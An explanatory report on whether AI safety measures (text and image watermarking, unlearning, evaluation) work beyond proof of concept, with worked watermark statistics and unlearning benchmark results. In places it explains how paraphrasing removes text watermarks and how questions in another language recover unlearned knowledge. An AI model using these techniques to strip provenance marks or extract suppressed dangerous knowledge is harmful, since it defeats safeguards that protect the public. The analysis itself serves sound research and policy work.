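# From Proof of Concept to Deployable AI Safety Measure: What Early Results Show and How to Report Them

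## What separates a proof of concept from a safety measure that works in use?

An AI safety measure is a technique or procedure that makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, or makes the harm easier to notice. Many begin as small experiments in which researchers build a prototype, test it under conditions they choose and publish the result. Governments have begun to regulate AI, and some of their requirements depend on measures whose best evidence still comes from such experiments. Four measures come up often in these laws and proposals.

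Watermarking hides a statistical or visual pattern in an AI system's output so that a matching detector can recognise it later. It is meant to let people know what a machine made. The European Union's AI Act has the same aim and requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format, as Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains.

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, specific knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons. It is meant to prevent users from getting dangerous help from the model, including users who download it and run it on their own computers, where the developer cannot monitor them.

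Forensic detection infers from a file's features whether an AI system produced it. It has the same aim as watermarking but does not need a mark from the generator, so it matters most when a fraudster has used a generator that does not add one.

Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can find security flaws in software. Policymakers want to use the results as evidence of whether a model is safe to release. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, lists Article 55 of the AI Act and California's SB-53 among the laws that treat documented testing as such evidence.

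### From 500 files to a platform

Suppose a research team builds a detector for AI-generated images and tests it on 250 photographs and 250 AI images. The detector wrongly flags 5 photographs and misses 10 AI images, so it is right 97% of the time. This is a proof of concept, an experiment showing that a measure works at least once under conditions the researchers chose. The team picked the photographs and the image generators, and nobody tried to fool the detector.

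A photo-sharing platform then installs the detector. Users upload screenshots, scans of old prints, pictures already retouched by their phones, and images from generators that did not exist when the team ran its test. Some users want to pass AI images off as photographs and keep trying until one gets through. Others complain that their holiday pictures were flagged, and somebody has to answer them. A deployable measure keeps its stated performance in ordinary use, at full scale, and against people who want it to fail, without requiring more money or staff time than its operator will commit.

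Researchers describe those people in a threat model, which states who may try to defeat a measure and with what access, skill and budget. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine learning systems, describes a threat model in terms of the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the image detector, the threat model might be that the adversary wants an AI image to pass as a photograph, knows how the detector works, may alter the image as long as it still looks convincing, and can submit a thousand attempts a day.

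Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. They also advise defenders to assume that the adversary knows the algorithm, because algorithms rarely stay secret, and to hide only something small and replaceable, such as a cryptographic key. Attackers must stay within the threat model too. An attack that uses means the defenders explicitly excluded does not refute their claim, though it may show that the claim was of little practical use.

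A feasibility claim is a statement to policymakers that developers can meet a safety requirement with existing or near-term technology. The head of the research team makes one if she tells a parliamentary committee that platforms can now detect AI images. Other feasibility claims are implicit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys policy instruments that rely on controls over AI chips and computing power, and finds that their technical feasibility has been assumed but not demonstrated.

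Feasibility can also be part of a legal standard. Article 50(2) of the AI Act, as quoted by the website ComplianceHub, requires marking that is "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible". The duty has covered new generative systems since 2 August 2026, and William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) says the grace period for older ones ends on 2 December 2026. According to a Polish news report, Geekweek's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów*, assessments of compliance also account for the cost of implementation and the limits of each type of content. On that reading, "technically feasible" covers more than whether a method exists.

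### Four meanings of "feasible"

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) distinguish technical feasibility (whether agreed engineering solutions are available) from institutional feasibility (whether government can put a rule into effect). This distinction is a useful starting point, but technical feasibility still covers several claims that need quite different evidence.

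The most modest claim is that somebody can do it once. One well-described experiment, such as the 500-file test, is enough to show this, though it is better if a second team has repeated it.

That the measure survives people who try to defeat it is a much stronger claim, and more files of the same kind will not establish it. Carlini and colleagues write the worst-case error of a system as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right]$$

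Here x is a file, y its true label, f the detector and L the penalty for a wrong answer. D measures how far an altered file x′ is from the original, and ε is the largest change the threat model allows. Without the maximum, the formula gives the ordinary average error, which a tester can estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand files. The maximum requires finding the most damaging permitted alteration of every file, which is usually computationally infeasible.

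Random trials can easily miss a rare failure that an adversary would deliberately look for. A system that fails once in a billion cases has just under a 0.1% chance of showing a failure in a million random trials. Evidence that a defence withstands adversaries therefore comes from adaptive attacks, in which capable people who know the defence design an attack against it and report how far they got. A failed attack is stronger evidence when more effort went into it. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues observed that most papers proposing defences soon turned out to be wrong. For the safeguards on general-purpose models, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that attacks succeed less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate.

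Even without an adversary, a measure may fail at full volume or cost too much. If users upload a million genuine photographs a day, the detector's 2% false positive rate means 20,000 wrong flags daily. That rate is also imprecise, because it comes from five errors in a sample of 250 photographs. Even if the platform's photographs resemble those in the test, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6,500 to 46,000 wrong flags a day.

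Operators can settle whether a safety measure works in use by trying it on their own traffic and counting errors, delays, computing costs and staff hours. Chemical engineers build demonstration plants for much the same reason, to learn whether a process that worked in a pilot also works, and is profitable, at industrial size. Readiness scales such as NASA's grade this kind of progress, but *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) warns that without strong governance, a system that was ready at deployment can later become "un-ready".

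A measure required by law usually also has to work when many organisations run it. One company can build a watermark and its detector together, but a platform that receives images from twenty companies' generators needs twenty detectors or a common standard, and some of those companies may be small, careless or unwilling. The evidence has to come from organisations that did not invent the measure, and from an authority that can check their work.

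Guha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no American agency was well placed or well resourced to audit AI systems. *Position* reports that by 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research had expanded their pre-release access to leading developers' models. That access is voluntary, so a legislator can learn little from it about developers who would rather not be tested. Bengio and colleagues add that an effective safeguard does not ensure safety by itself, because adoption varies between developers.

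The same mechanism can satisfy one of these meanings and not another. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty mechanisms for governing AI models while they run, such as monitoring how customers use them. For fifteen of these mechanisms, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial production. But none is rated adequate against a deployer with a state's capabilities, and people who retrain a model can remove the controls inside it. Ansari therefore assesses a mechanism's readiness against a named adversary. The readiness ratings are one author's judgement, although a second rater who checked seven of them agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

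The requirement may still not be worth having. Guha and colleagues ask separately whether companies can comply and whether compliance would reduce the harm at a feasible cost. They cite a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training spent an hour asking chatbots about pandemic pathogens. The exercise contributed to calls to register or license language models, but Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. On that evidence, companies could have fully complied with a registration rule without reducing the danger much. Assessments of the danger have since changed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Showing that a particular rule would reduce that danger still requires separate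 evidence.

### What a demonstration refutes

Early demonstrations are useful in policy debates because they can refute the claim that a requirement is impossible. The claim "No software can tell an AI image from a photograph" covers every method and every set of conditions, so one counterexample disproves it. If a trade association makes this objection to a draft law, the 500-file test fully answers it. Legislators may then reasonably fund a larger trial or ask the association whether it has a stronger objection.

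The experiment refutes only the objection that no known method can do the task. It doesn't show whether the detector would do as well on other images, whether it would still work against an adversary, how much it would cost to run, or whether another company could operate it.

Guha and colleagues also describe technical obstacles that a working prototype does not remove. Experts may disagree about what counts as success, as they do about fairness, and a method that works may damage something else of value. Guha and colleagues use the example of a rule that every AI system must explain its predictions. The most advanced systems are hard to explain with existing methods, experts dispute which methods are right, and explanations may make predictions less accurate. A prototype that explains one advanced model would address only the first of these problems.

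Bengio and colleagues show how to describe such a result without overstating it. They cite a proof of concept in which tools for analysing a language model's internal computation helped evaluators identify harmful behaviour. They add that such methods are not in common use, and that nobody has shown them to compete with other ways of evaluating models. A policymaker can conclude from this that the approach is worth funding, but not that a regulator could require it next year.

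One successful attack shows that a safety measure can be defeated, but not that ordinary users could carry out the attack or that it would also work against a revised version of the measure.

### Relying too early and dismissing too soon

Policymakers can misjudge an early result in two opposite ways. The first is to rely on an immature measure, writing it into law or dropping other protections because an experiment went well. The platform's users, for instance, may start to treat every image without a flag as genuine, which makes a forged image that the detector misses more credible than it would be without the detector. Guha and colleagues warn that rules which ignore feasibility are cosmetic at best and counterproductive at worst. *Position* cites Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that human overseers "correctly interpret" a system's output. The Act sets no threshold for correctness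 and no method for verifying it, so a company could document its compliance without anyone knowing whether its overseers understand the output.

The opposite error is to dismiss a promising measure for failing a test it doesn't need to pass to serve its purpose. For example, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that people can remove or forge watermarks, but still consider them useful, partly because several imperfect safeguards together can stop more than any one alone. A watermark that a skilled user can remove will still identify the output of the many people who never try to remove it.

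Text watermarking shows how quickly a judgment about a safety measure can become outdated. In 2024, Guha and colleagues described reliable watermarking as heavily disputed, particularly for text. In August 2026, as the European duty took effect, Anthropic explained how it would mark the text of its model Claude, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reported that experts rejected claims that watermarking makes AI writing worse. A legislator who assumed in 2024 that no developer would try to watermark text would have been wrong, although Anthropic's announcement does not show that the mark survives paraphrasing.

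Some failures do justify dismissing a measure, and failing an easy test is a much stronger reason to do so than being defeated by a determined expert. Carlini and colleagues note that a system that withstands tiny, tightly limited changes to its input may still fail against a realistic attacker, but one that fails against those changes will almost certainly fail against the realistic attacker too.

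Acting early can entrench safety measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." Which risk is worse depends on how the measure will be used. A detector or watermark that experts can defeat may be good enough for a rule meant to label everyday AI pictures on social media. It would not be good enough for a court deciding whether a photograph is genuine, because someone who forges evidence has a strong reason to hire an expert.

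## What had been shown about watermarking when lawmakers began to require it?

Watermarks are harder to hide in text than in photographs. A program can slightly darken thousands of pixels without anyone noticing, but it can't change a word by an imperceptible amount. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a green-list scheme that puts the watermark in the choices a language model already makes at random. The scheme is simple enough to work through by hand, and the arithmetic explains why the watermark is hard to detect in short or heavily edited texts.

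### A pattern in the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The green-list scheme changes this process as follows:

1. The software combines the previous token with a key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
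2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. The same key and the same previous token always produce the same split.
3. The software adds a bonus δ (delta) to the score of every green token, and the model draws its next token from the adjusted probabilities.

A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e², or about 7.4. Suppose a restaurant review could continue equally well with "tasty" or "delicious", and only "tasty" is green. The chance of "tasty" rises from 50% to about 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "delicious" has the advantage elsewhere, and a reader sees nothing odd.

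Sometimes the model has almost no choice of next word. After "Barack" it may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%, and even if "Obama" is red and every alternative is green, the bonus only lowers that probability to about 99%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe such text as low in entropy, meaning that each word largely determines the next. The bonus does little harm to this kind of text, but it also gives a detector little evidence of the watermark.

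The detector doesn't need the language model. It uses the key to rebuild the lists, counts the green tokens G in a text of T tokens, and computes

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

A writer who doesn't know the lists will use γT green tokens on average. The numerator is the number of green tokens above that average, and the denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set their threshold at z = 4, which about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts should exceed.

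### What length and editing do to the signal

With γ = 0.5, a 200-token text would have 100 green tokens by chance. If 65% of its tokens are green, it has 130, and z is 30/7.07, or 4.24. If somebody then rewrites half the text without knowing the green lists, the untouched 100 tokens still include 65 green ones, but the new 100 include only 50. The total falls to 115 and z to 2.12, well below the threshold. An 800-token text with half of it rewritten in the same way would have 460 green tokens against an expected 400, and z would again be 4.24.

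These are averages, and individual texts scatter around them. If each token is independent of the others, the share of texts that the detector would catch looks like this:

| Text | Expected green tokens | Expected z | Share above z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 130 | 4.24 | about 59% |
| 200 tokens, half rewritten | 115 | 2.12 | about 3% |
| 800 tokens, unedited | 520 | 8.49 | nearly all |
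| 800 tokens, half rewritten | 460 | 4.24 | about 60% |

An operator could lower the threshold to 2 to catch more of the edited texts, but the detector would then flag about 2.3% of human-written texts.

More generally, if a share p of the original tokens is green and somebody rewrites a share r of them, the expected score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{(p-\gamma)\sqrt{T}}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

The watermark signal shrinks in proportion to the share of the text that is rewritten, but grows only with the square root of the text's length. Rewriting half the text means the detector needs four times as much text, and rewriting three quarters means it needs sixteen times as much.

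The example also favours the watermark by assuming that the rewritten half forms whole passages. Each token's colour depends on the token before it, so changing one token can also spoil the evidence from the next. If the changes are scattered at random, only about a quarter of the tokens are both unchanged and preceded by an unchanged token, and z for the 200-token text falls to about 1.06.

Designers can make the lists depend on more than one preceding token. If the lists depend on only one, an observer who collects enough output can work out parts of them. Using five makes the lists much harder to learn, but one changed word can then disturb the colours of the next five tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggested a window of two or three for the basic scheme.

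### The evidence in July 2023

Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open language model, which generated roughly 500 continuations of news-like web text, each 200 tokens long. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, nearly 80% of the tokens were green, a stronger mark than in the worked example, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages at a threshold of z = 4. Most of the passages it missed were ones where the model had few plausible next tokens, such as text it had memorised.

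The detector raised no false alarms in the runs for which Kirchenbauer and colleagues tabulate error rates. But 500 texts are too few to confirm an error rate of 3 in 100,000, since a detector that is wrong 0.6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on them. The 3 in 100,000 figure is a theoretical calculation that assumes the lists are random. A human text that keeps repeating a phrase can break this assumption, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues advise counting each repeated phrase only once.

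They also attacked their own watermark by having another language model replace words in 500 marked passages. When it replaced up to 10% of the tokens, the detector's AUC fell by only 0.01. AUC measures how well the detector separates marked from unmarked text, and a perfect score is 1. At 30%, the watermark degraded badly, and so did the writing. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text, roughly tripled.

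The threat model for this test assumed that the attacker had no unmarked model nearly as good as the marked one, and it excluded people who paraphrase by hand. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reasoned that somebody with an equally good unmarked model could use it instead of rewriting marked text. That is a fair argument about who would bother to attack, but it doesn't show policymakers how often the mark survives when a user does have a good rewriting tool. The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka expects moderate to severe rephrasing by another model to remove this kind of watermark, possibly making the text somewhat worse.

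Kirchenbauer and colleagues also calculated that if an attacker with full knowledge of the lists changed 200 of 1,000 tokens, z would be about 6.3. This calculation is for a stricter version of the scheme, in which the model never uses a red token. They did not recommend that version because it forbids words such as "Obama" even when they are plainly the right ones.

In June 2023 the follow-up *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* examined variations on the design that might be more reliable. A month later, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including a promise to develop ways for users to know when content is AI-generated, such as watermarking. The detailed text of this promise concerned audio and visual content, so tests on written text were not direct evidence that the companies could keep it.

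Researchers had studied hidden marks in images for decades, but Google's own system was not yet public. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) dates the system's first announcement to August 2023. The paper found that earlier benchmarks and methods often ignored important threat models or the demands of deployment, and that there was little agreement on which alterations a watermark should survive. Researchers had shown that what the companies promised was possible, but they had not yet agreed on how to judge whether a watermark was robust.

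### SynthID-Text and the Gemini trial

Google DeepMind's method for text, SynthID-Text, also uses a key and the preceding tokens, but it adds no bonus to the model's scores. It draws candidate words from the model's own probabilities and uses the key to choose among them. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes the choice as a knockout tournament. With m keys, 2ᵐ candidates enter, and the same word may enter several times. In each round, the software computes a bit for each candidate from that round's key, the preceding tokens and the candidate word. A candidate with a 1 beats a candidate with a 0, and the software breaks ties at random.

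When two different words compete, the winner has a 0 only if both do, which happens a quarter of the time, so it has a 1 three-quarters of the time. A detector with the keys recomputes the bits for every token in a text and averages them. The average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

This design changes the writing less, because the tournament can only choose words that the model might have picked anyway. The software also leaves a word unmarked if the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the response. With that rule, the text as a whole keeps the distribution it would have had without the mark, averaged over possible keys. Nature Asia describes a second mode, which lowers quality slightly to strengthen the signal. Neither mode can influence the choice where the text allows only one word, because a tournament in which every candidate is "Obama" must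 pick "Obama".

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on several models and then in live use. Google served a watermarked version of Gemini to part of its traffic and compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the unwatermarked model. Across nearly 20 million responses, there was no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, human raters comparing watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality.

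Dathathri and colleagues present the live experiment as a demonstration that watermarking is feasible in large production systems. It is good evidence of feasibility in one sense, because a company ran the watermark on real users' requests without a visible loss of satisfaction, and Dathathri and colleagues report that it added very little delay. A 500-passage experiment could not have shown either result.

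The trial did not test whether the mark survived once users had copied, shortened or rewritten the answers. It also did not measure how often a detector would wrongly flag human writing on the open web. Ratings are a coarse measure of quality, because users may not notice small errors and may not rate an answer. Desyatirikov cites academic studies of text watermarks which found that they reduced usefulness for later tasks and made models worse at following instructions. Those studies used different methods and models, so they do not contradict the Gemini result, but they are a reason not to treat it as proof that no text watermark affects quality.

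Pushmeet Kohli, a co-author of the Gemini work, told Axios that a watermark should preserve the text's meaning and quality, and that the tool should work accurately and run at large scale without high computing costs (*Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool*, 2024). He did not include resistance to deliberate removal among these aims.

### Article 50(2) and the 200-token rule

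The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, four months before Dathathri and colleagues published their results. Article 50(2) covers text, audio, images and video. It requires outputs to carry a machine-readable mark and to be "detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marking must be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible, which depends on the type of content, cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

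For text, legislators could draw on the experiments of 2023 and on Google's own description of SynthID-Text. In May, a month before the Act's date, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that SynthID "isn't a silver bullet for identifying AI generated content", though it could be a building block for better tools. Even if the Gemini trial had been published earlier, it would not have supplied the missing evidence on robustness.

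Image watermarking had reached a much larger scale by the time the European Union published guidance on the duty in June 2026. Gowal and colleagues reported in October 2025 that Google had used SynthID-Image to mark over ten billion images and video frames. The system uses one neural network to add the mark to a finished picture and another to find it, so it can work with any image generator. In the developers' own tests, a version for outside partners detected marks better than competing methods after many kinds of ordinary alterations, with every method set to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

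Google watermarked ten billion images and frames, but that figure doesn't measure how many watermarks were still readable after people had cropped, compressed and reposted the pictures. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they concentrated on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

The guidance is the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, or Transparency Code, which companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance. Its signatories accept that in most cases no single marking technique is enough. Images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs need both a watermark and signed metadata, a cryptographic record of origin attached to the file. Plain text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, so it must rely on the watermark alone.

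Signatories must watermark plain text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. The drafters exempt shorter texts because in many cases nobody can watermark them with even basic reliability, and they expect the limit to fall as methods improve. They also acknowledge that watermarks in text above 200 tokens may be less reliable than in very long text, so they let companies offer text detectors only to verified experts.

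In January 2023 Kirchenbauer and colleagues described their watermark as detectable in as few as 25 tokens, which is possible when a model has many good words to choose from. The drafters were more cautious and set a minimum of 200 tokens, but they attached no detection rate to "basic" reliability. Two companies could therefore both mark everything over 200 tokens and offer very different chances of detection. In the worked example, a 200-token text has about a 59% chance of passing the threshold if nobody edits it and a 3% chance if somebody rewrites half. With the stronger mark in the OPT experiment, nearly every unedited passage of that length passed.

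The Code does call for robustness to paraphrasing and repeated translation, as far as technically feasible. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies may use their own to test this. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, argue that no text watermark can offer a universal guarantee, because strong watermarking, in which nobody can remove the mark without spoiling the text, is impossible against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Ordinary editing also weakens the statistical evidence that a text is marked, and some human writing may resemble marked text.

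The impossibility result means that no one can promise a watermark will survive every determined attacker. It doesn't establish how much effort removal takes or how many people will make that effort. The Gemini trial measured neither, so both still need to be measured.

### What Anthropic adopted, and the limits it stated

Anthropic signed the Code in July 2026 and announced in August that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) cites Google's ratings trial as evidence that the watermark does not reduce quality, and adds that internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. Anthropic gives no figure for robustness, saying only that light editing probably won't remove the mark completely and that a complete rewrite will.

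The mark is weak in short passages, in factual statements with only one correct wording, and in most code, because the model has few free choices there. If a user asks Claude only to correct an essay's grammar, nearly all the words remain the user's, and the corrections may be too few for the mark to be detected. A translation by Claude carries the mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chooses every word.

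A positive result means that Claude was probably involved at some stage, but it does not show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. A negative result is even less informative, because the text may come from a person, another company's model or a Claude model that did not yet have the watermark.

Anthropic had extended text watermarks to many older models by early December 2026, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The company warns that the mark may be unreliable on six of them when a developer changes certain settings that control how the model samples words. A laboratory test with fixed settings would not reveal this problem. Anthropic's two explanations describe many ways detection can fail, but neither gives a detection rate or a false positive rate.

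OpenAI also explained how it would comply, but Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* that OpenAI's watermarking still focused on images and audio. Each provider has its own key and may use its own method, so a detector for Claude's watermark cannot recognise text from a competitor.

### What outside tests have found

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) observed in September that the public could not check companies' assurances about their text watermarks. Some users feared, for example, that watermarking would damage code. Nemecek and colleagues consider it rational for people to assume the worst when nobody independent can check a company's claims.

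Desyatirikov tested whether a researcher without the key could tell that Claude's output was watermarked. He started with a published test that had worked on models the researchers had watermarked themselves. The test detected no watermark in ten initial configurations on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

A redesigned test then found a clear pattern in 4,965 responses from Fable. The pattern was absent from 5,850 responses by one related model and 2,304 by another, neither of which had a text watermark at the time. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and the uneven spread of those refusals might have produced a pattern by itself. The result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance.

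Desyatirikov repeated the test in November, after Anthropic had marked both related models. One of them now showed a pattern like Fable's, and the other still showed none. An unmarked open model had meanwhile produced a shift just as large as Fable's. He thinks a watermark is the most plausible explanation for what he saw in Fable, but he could not confirm this without access to Anthropic's detector.

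The failed attempts are not evidence that Claude's watermark is missing or weak, because a detector with the key can find marks that an outsider cannot, and Desyatirikov did not test how editing affects the marks. His audit shows how little an outside researcher could establish three months after the legal duty took effect. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview open to eligible regulators, journalists and independent researchers, among others, so better evidence may follow. Desyatirikov has asked for access.

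The robustness results described above for Google's image watermark come from its developers and concern the variant for outside partners. In October 2025, Gowal and colleagues wrote that the service for checking Google's own watermarks was available to trusted testers.

### Where a watermark can be relied on

The evidence is strongest for long, unaltered content from people who have no reason to hide where it came from. For example, a company that uses Claude to write product descriptions may need to show that the descriptions carry the required mark. It knows which model it used, can check the text before anyone edits it, and gains nothing by removing the mark. Watermarks also suit developers who want to keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models, one of the uses Kirchenbauer and colleagues had in mind. Much of that text will be on the web in its original form, and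 a developer can tolerate missing some of it. However, the developer would need access to the detector of every provider whose text it wants to exclude.

A platform can reasonably use image watermarks to label pictures that users post without trying to disguise them. The developers' tests suggest that these watermarks survive common processing, and missing an occasional picture does limited harm as long as nobody treats unlabelled pictures as genuine.

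The evidence does not support using a text watermark to decide whether a student cheated. The detector may flag a student who wrote an essay in Spanish and had Claude translate it, and may miss one who had Claude write the essay and then paraphrased it thoroughly. The evidence for using watermarks to prevent fraud is even weaker, because a fraudster can choose a generator that adds no mark. An editor who finds no watermark in a reader's letter learns almost nothing about who wrote it, especially if the letter is shorter than 200 tokens.

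## Does unlearning remove dangerous knowledge from a model?

Unlearning tries to stop a model from producing certain text at all, whereas a watermark identifies text after the model has written it. A developer might want its model to teach school biology but not to help anyone make a virus more contagious. The developer can't simply delete the dangerous knowledge, because training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, and nobody can cleanly pick out the ones that hold a particular fact. Researchers therefore adjust the weights with further training and then test whether the knowledge is gone, but the answer depends on how they define "gone".

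### Two definitions of unlearning

Under the strict definition, an unlearned model must be equivalent to one that never saw the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) defend this definition in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (LLMs are large language models). If D is the training data and F is the part to be forgotten, they require

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D\setminus F})\big)\le\tau$$

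Θ′ is the model after unlearning, and Θ with the subscript D∖F is a model trained from scratch on everything except F. Training is partly random, so ℒ stands for the range of models that each procedure might produce. Dist measures how much the two ranges differ, in either weights or behaviour, and τ is the largest difference allowed. Exact unlearning allows no difference, and developers of large models can rarely achieve it.

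The looser definition requires only that the model no longer outputs the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) calls the strict goal "removal" and the looser one "suppression".

Suppose a developer wants a model to forget 1,000 virology papers and writes 100 four-choice questions about them. The model answers 80 correctly before unlearning and 25 afterwards, the score expected from guessing. On this test, the developer has suppressed the knowledge. But a model retrained without the papers might answer 45 correctly, because textbooks and news reports cover some of the same facts. The unlearned model would then not be equivalent to the retrained one, even though its lower score looks better.

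A score of 45 wouldn't prove equivalence either, because two models can give the same answers to 100 questions and still differ on other questions or respond differently to further training. A question test can therefore support the looser claim for questions like those in the test, but it can't establish the strict one.

The difference matters most when data has taught a model a general skill. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked solutions to math problems without permission. If the model still solves new problems better than it would have without those solutions, it has kept what it gained from them, even if it refuses to answer the original problems and may seem to have forgotten them.

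### *Who's Harry Potter?*

In an early demonstration of unlearning, *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Meta's open model Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. They trained it to predict what a model that had never read the books might have written. They didn't simply penalise it for correctly predicting the next word of the novels, because most of those predictions depend on knowing English. Penalising it on the sentence "Hello. My name is Harry", for example, would teach it to misunderstand "my name is".

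They estimated those predictions partly by training a second copy of the model further on the books and seeing which words became more likely. If v is the list of scores that a model gives to possible next words, they calculated

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

The reinforced model is the copy with extra training. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores that the extra training raised. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. For example, if the extra training raised the score of "Ron" from 10 to 11, its generic score would fall to 5, below a neutral word whose score stayed at 8.

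This didn't work when the original model predicted a name with near certainty. Eldan and Russinovich therefore also asked GPT-4 for distinctive expressions from the books and neutral replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They replaced about 1,500 of these expressions, recorded what the original model predicted for the altered text, and combined the two methods. Finally, they trained the model to give the generic predictions for the original passages.

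The final training took one to two hours of GPU time, compared with 184,000 hours for Llama's original training. Afterwards, when asked to complete "Harry Potter's two best friends are", the model wrote "a talking cat and a dragon". On 300 prompts designed to draw out knowledge of the books, the model's familiarity score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Its scores on seven general benchmarks fell by at most 2.6 percentage points.

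Eldan and Russinovich claim in their abstract that the technique "effectively erases" the model's ability to recall Harry Potter content. They are more careful elsewhere in the paper, where they call the work a proof of concept and warn that their prompts might miss knowledge that an adversary could extract. They had already found some leaks, such as the model including "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and they published the model so that others could challenge it.

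*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes asking questions in Russian as an easy way to get at knowledge a model was supposed to have unlearned. When asked in Russian, the model identified Harry Potter as a character in J.K. Rowling's novels and Snape as a teacher at a school of magic. These answers show that the model still knew who Harry Potter was, but they are encyclopedia facts, so they don't show that it could still recite the books.

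Eldan and Russinovich also doubted that their method would work as well on textbooks and other non-fiction, which contain fewer distinctive names and more general ideas. This concern applies to dangerous biology, which is much closer to textbook material than to a fantasy novel.

### WMDP and RMU

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tested unlearning on knowledge that could contribute to an attack. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions exclude sensitive information and cover closely related knowledge instead. They reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a workable plan.

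An early version of the paper has 4,157 questions and an unlearning method called CUT. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 questions and a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. Both methods work on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer calculates from a text and passes to the next. Training uses a forget set, such as biology papers, and a retain set of harmless text. It minimises

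$$\big\|M_{\text{new}}(x_f)-t(x_f)\big\|^2+\alpha\,\big\|M_{\text{new}}(x_r)-M_{\text{old}}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

M gives the activations at a chosen layer for a forget text x_f or a retain text x_r. The first term pushes the activations for dangerous text towards a target t. The second term, weighted by α, keeps the activations for harmless text close to those of the original model.

CUT compares the model's activations for "You are a novice at bioterrorism" and "You are an expert at bioterrorism", then shifts activations towards those for the novice prompt. According to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), RMU disturbs the activations within a few neighbouring layers without targeting particular features of the knowledge. Both methods alter the activations that later layers receive when the text is about a forbidden subject, which makes the model's answers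 unreliable.

Li and colleagues report these accuracies for CUT on two open models:

| Test | Zephyr-7B before | Zephyr-7B after | Yi-34B before | Yi-34B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 65.5% | 29.3% | 76.3% | 30.9% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9% | 24.9% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 58.5% | 57.0% | 72.9% | 69.0% |

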